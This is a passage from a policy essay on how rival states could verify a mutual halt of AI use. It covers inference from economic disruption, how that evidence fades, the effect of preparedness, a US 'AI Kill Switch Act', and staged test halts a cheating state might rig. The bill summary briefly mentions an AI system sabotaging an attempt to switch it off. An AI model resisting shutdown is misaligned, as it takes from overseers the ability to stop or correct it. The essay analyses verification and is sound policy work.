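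The two states also get different evidence, and the one that suffers more from the halt will probably be less sure that its rival has halted too. Suppose both halt sincerely and the probabilities from the earlier table apply. The more dependent state will probably show strong disruption, after which its rival will put the chance of a sham at only 2 per cent. The less dependent state will probably have a quiet month, which will raise the more dependent state's estimate of a sham from 30 to 36 per cent.

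The less dependent state could make up for this by accepting more inspections. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace technical verification methods that don't yet work. The less dependent state might object that it would be opening more of its territory than its rival would. The rival could answer that the less dependent state has more need to prove its halt is real, because its shops and hospitals hardly use AI and a public-only halt would disrupt it very little.

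Openness can matter as much as dependence. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspectors, and they found that the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. A rival could learn more from a country with a free press and published accounts that depends only moderately on AI than from a closed country that depends on it heavily.

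### Evidence that fades

The probabilities in the first example are for the first month. As people find substitutes, disruption becomes less likely even if the AI stays off. Suppose that in the sixth month strong disruption has a probability of 0.4 under a full halt, 0.35 under a public-only halt and 0.05 under a sham, and that in the twelfth month the figures are 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05. An observer who initially put the chance of a sham at 30 per cent, began watching in the first month and saw no strong disruption would raise that estimate to 74 per cent. If the observer began in the sixth month, the same observation would raise it only to 40 per cent, and in the twelfth only to 32 per cent.

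A state could exploit this by halting and then quietly resuming. It could switch off all its AI for three months, suffer real disruption and convince everyone that it had halted. If it switched some systems back on in the sixth month, services would improve, but people would expect them to improve anyway. The losses of the first three months wouldn't show that the halt was still in place in the sixth.

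By then the observer should look at what replaced the AI. Japan kept buying extra gas for as long as its reactors were off, and a country without AI has to keep employing the people who do the AI's work. If banks hired 6,000 clerks in the first three months and dismissed 5,000 of them in the sixth month, without closing branches or losing customers, something else is probably doing the clerks' work. A cheating state could order the banks to keep the clerks, but it would then lose most of the savings from bringing back the AI.

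Adaptation also helps the agreement, because a country that has learned to manage without AI gains less by bringing it back, so its government is under less pressure to resume. Both this pressure and the evidence from disruption are strongest in the first months and weaker after a year. But this applies to ordinary services, while an army or a research laboratory may want its AI back as much as ever.

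### Planning for a shutdown

Sensible governments and firms prepare for the loss of AI, but successful preparation makes a real halt harder to see. The American Banker column *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* recommends that banks include AI in their continuity exercises, so that they know which processes depend on it and what they could fall back on. The UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury expect financial firms to recover quickly from disruption, according to their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*. Barnett and colleagues want fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that AI can't set off a chain of failures.

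Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. If the system caused a serious incident outside testing, such as sabotaging an attempt to switch it off, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these things. A company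 that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or to "an earlier version of such technology". It would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These are good ways to protect the public, but a foreign observer would see very little disruption at a hospital that switched to last year's model within an hour. The hospital would also still be using AI, so this would not be a full halt if the promise covered all AI.

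The bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights, which would make the model easy to restart. The company would also have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would then check by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". These are direct checks, which a government can order inside its own borders. Non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so a rival government couldn't use those laws to request it, though the United States might choose to share some of it. A model that a developer used only internally would fall outside the bill's definition unless the department widened it. An order could therefore shut down a public service while the developer's unreleased models kept running.

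Good preparation makes a halt less visible in the economy, but also less expensive. Suppose preparation moves a country from the high-dependence figures to the low ones, and makes a sincere halt so much less expensive that the observer raises the starting probability of a full halt from 0.4 to 0.6, with 0.2 for each alternative. After a quiet month, the observer would put the chance of a full halt at 55 per cent. For an unprepared country, the chance would be 59 per cent after strong disruption and 10 per cent after a quiet month.

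The increase from 0.4 to 0.6 is the weak point in this example. Backups for shops and hospitals also make a public-only halt less disruptive, so preparation is better evidence that the public can manage without AI than that the army will. An observer might reasonably raise the probabilities of both kinds of halt and lower only the probability of a sham. The preparation would be more informative if the army also retrained its staff to work without AI and let outsiders watch.

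### Measuring dependence with test halts

Countries could keep their backups and still preserve some of the evidence by finding out beforehand how much disruption a halt should cause. Two rivals could agree to switch off AI in one industry for three days, with inspectors confirming that it was off. If helpline waits rose from two minutes to 20, they would know roughly what to expect in a longer halt and could stop arguing about whether the country was "dependent". If a full halt cost $100 million a day, a three-day test in a tenth of the economy would cost about $30 million, or 1 per cent of the cost of a month-long halt. There seems to be no precedent for such a test between states, though banks' continuity exercises are loosely similar.

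The states could also switch off AI in stages, but this has a pitfall, as the call centre from the start of the argument shows. The centre receives 10,000 calls a day, and AI answers 7,000 of them. If the AI stops, other arrangements can handle up to 4,000 of those 7,000.

| Share of the AI switched off | Calls that AI no longer answers | Calls absorbed | Calls unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,750 | 1,750 | 0 |
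| 50% | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0 |
| 75% | 5,250 | 4,000 | 1,250 |
| 100% | 7,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

After the first two stages, an observer would think that the centre didn't depend on AI at all, so a staged test is useful only if it shuts down most of the AI. The results are then quite precise. If the centre later leaves 1,250 calls a day unanswered during a supposed full halt, about a quarter of its AI may still be running.

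A state that planned to cheat would try to make the test understate the disruption caused by a full halt. It could hire temporary clerks who could take another 1,750 calls. With the AI completely off, only 1,250 calls would go unanswered, and the observer would record that as the effect of a full halt. The state could later dismiss the clerks and leave a quarter of the AI running, and the number of unanswered calls would match the test exactly. A state that planned a complete sham could persuade the observer that it depended little on the AI. In the first example, that would reduce the observer's estimated probability of a sham after a quiet month from 0.74 to 0.36.

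A state might instead exaggerate the disruption a test causes. It could slow down its own hospitals to win an exemption for them, or to get larger payments from a less dependent rival. The state would also learn from any test, manipulated or not, which signs the observer watches.

The observer has some defences. Inspectors could count the staff as well as check the computers. A lottery could pick the industry and the date with only a few days' notice, which would leave less time to hire clerks or stockpile finished work. The best check may be to compare the test with an unplanned outage, which no government can prepare for, though this works only for short tests. If 2 per cent of calls went unanswered in a three-hour test and 20 per cent in a three-hour outage of the same system, the state had probably prepared for the test.

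Tests also bring back the problem of exposing weaknesses. A rival that watched a port work without AI for three days would learn how to cripple it. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could monitor a state and report only whether it was complying. For a test halt, this body could keep the detailed measurements secret and later announce whether the disruption in the real halt was within the expected range. Both sides would have to trust the body, and that trust would be hard to win. The CIA infiltrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq, and a state that remembered this might keep inspectors away from its most important industries.

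Even an honest test would mostly measure how much the public depends on AI. If an army let inspectors watch it switch off its AI for three days, they would learn how its offices manage without AI, but after they left they could not tell whether the army had switched it back on.
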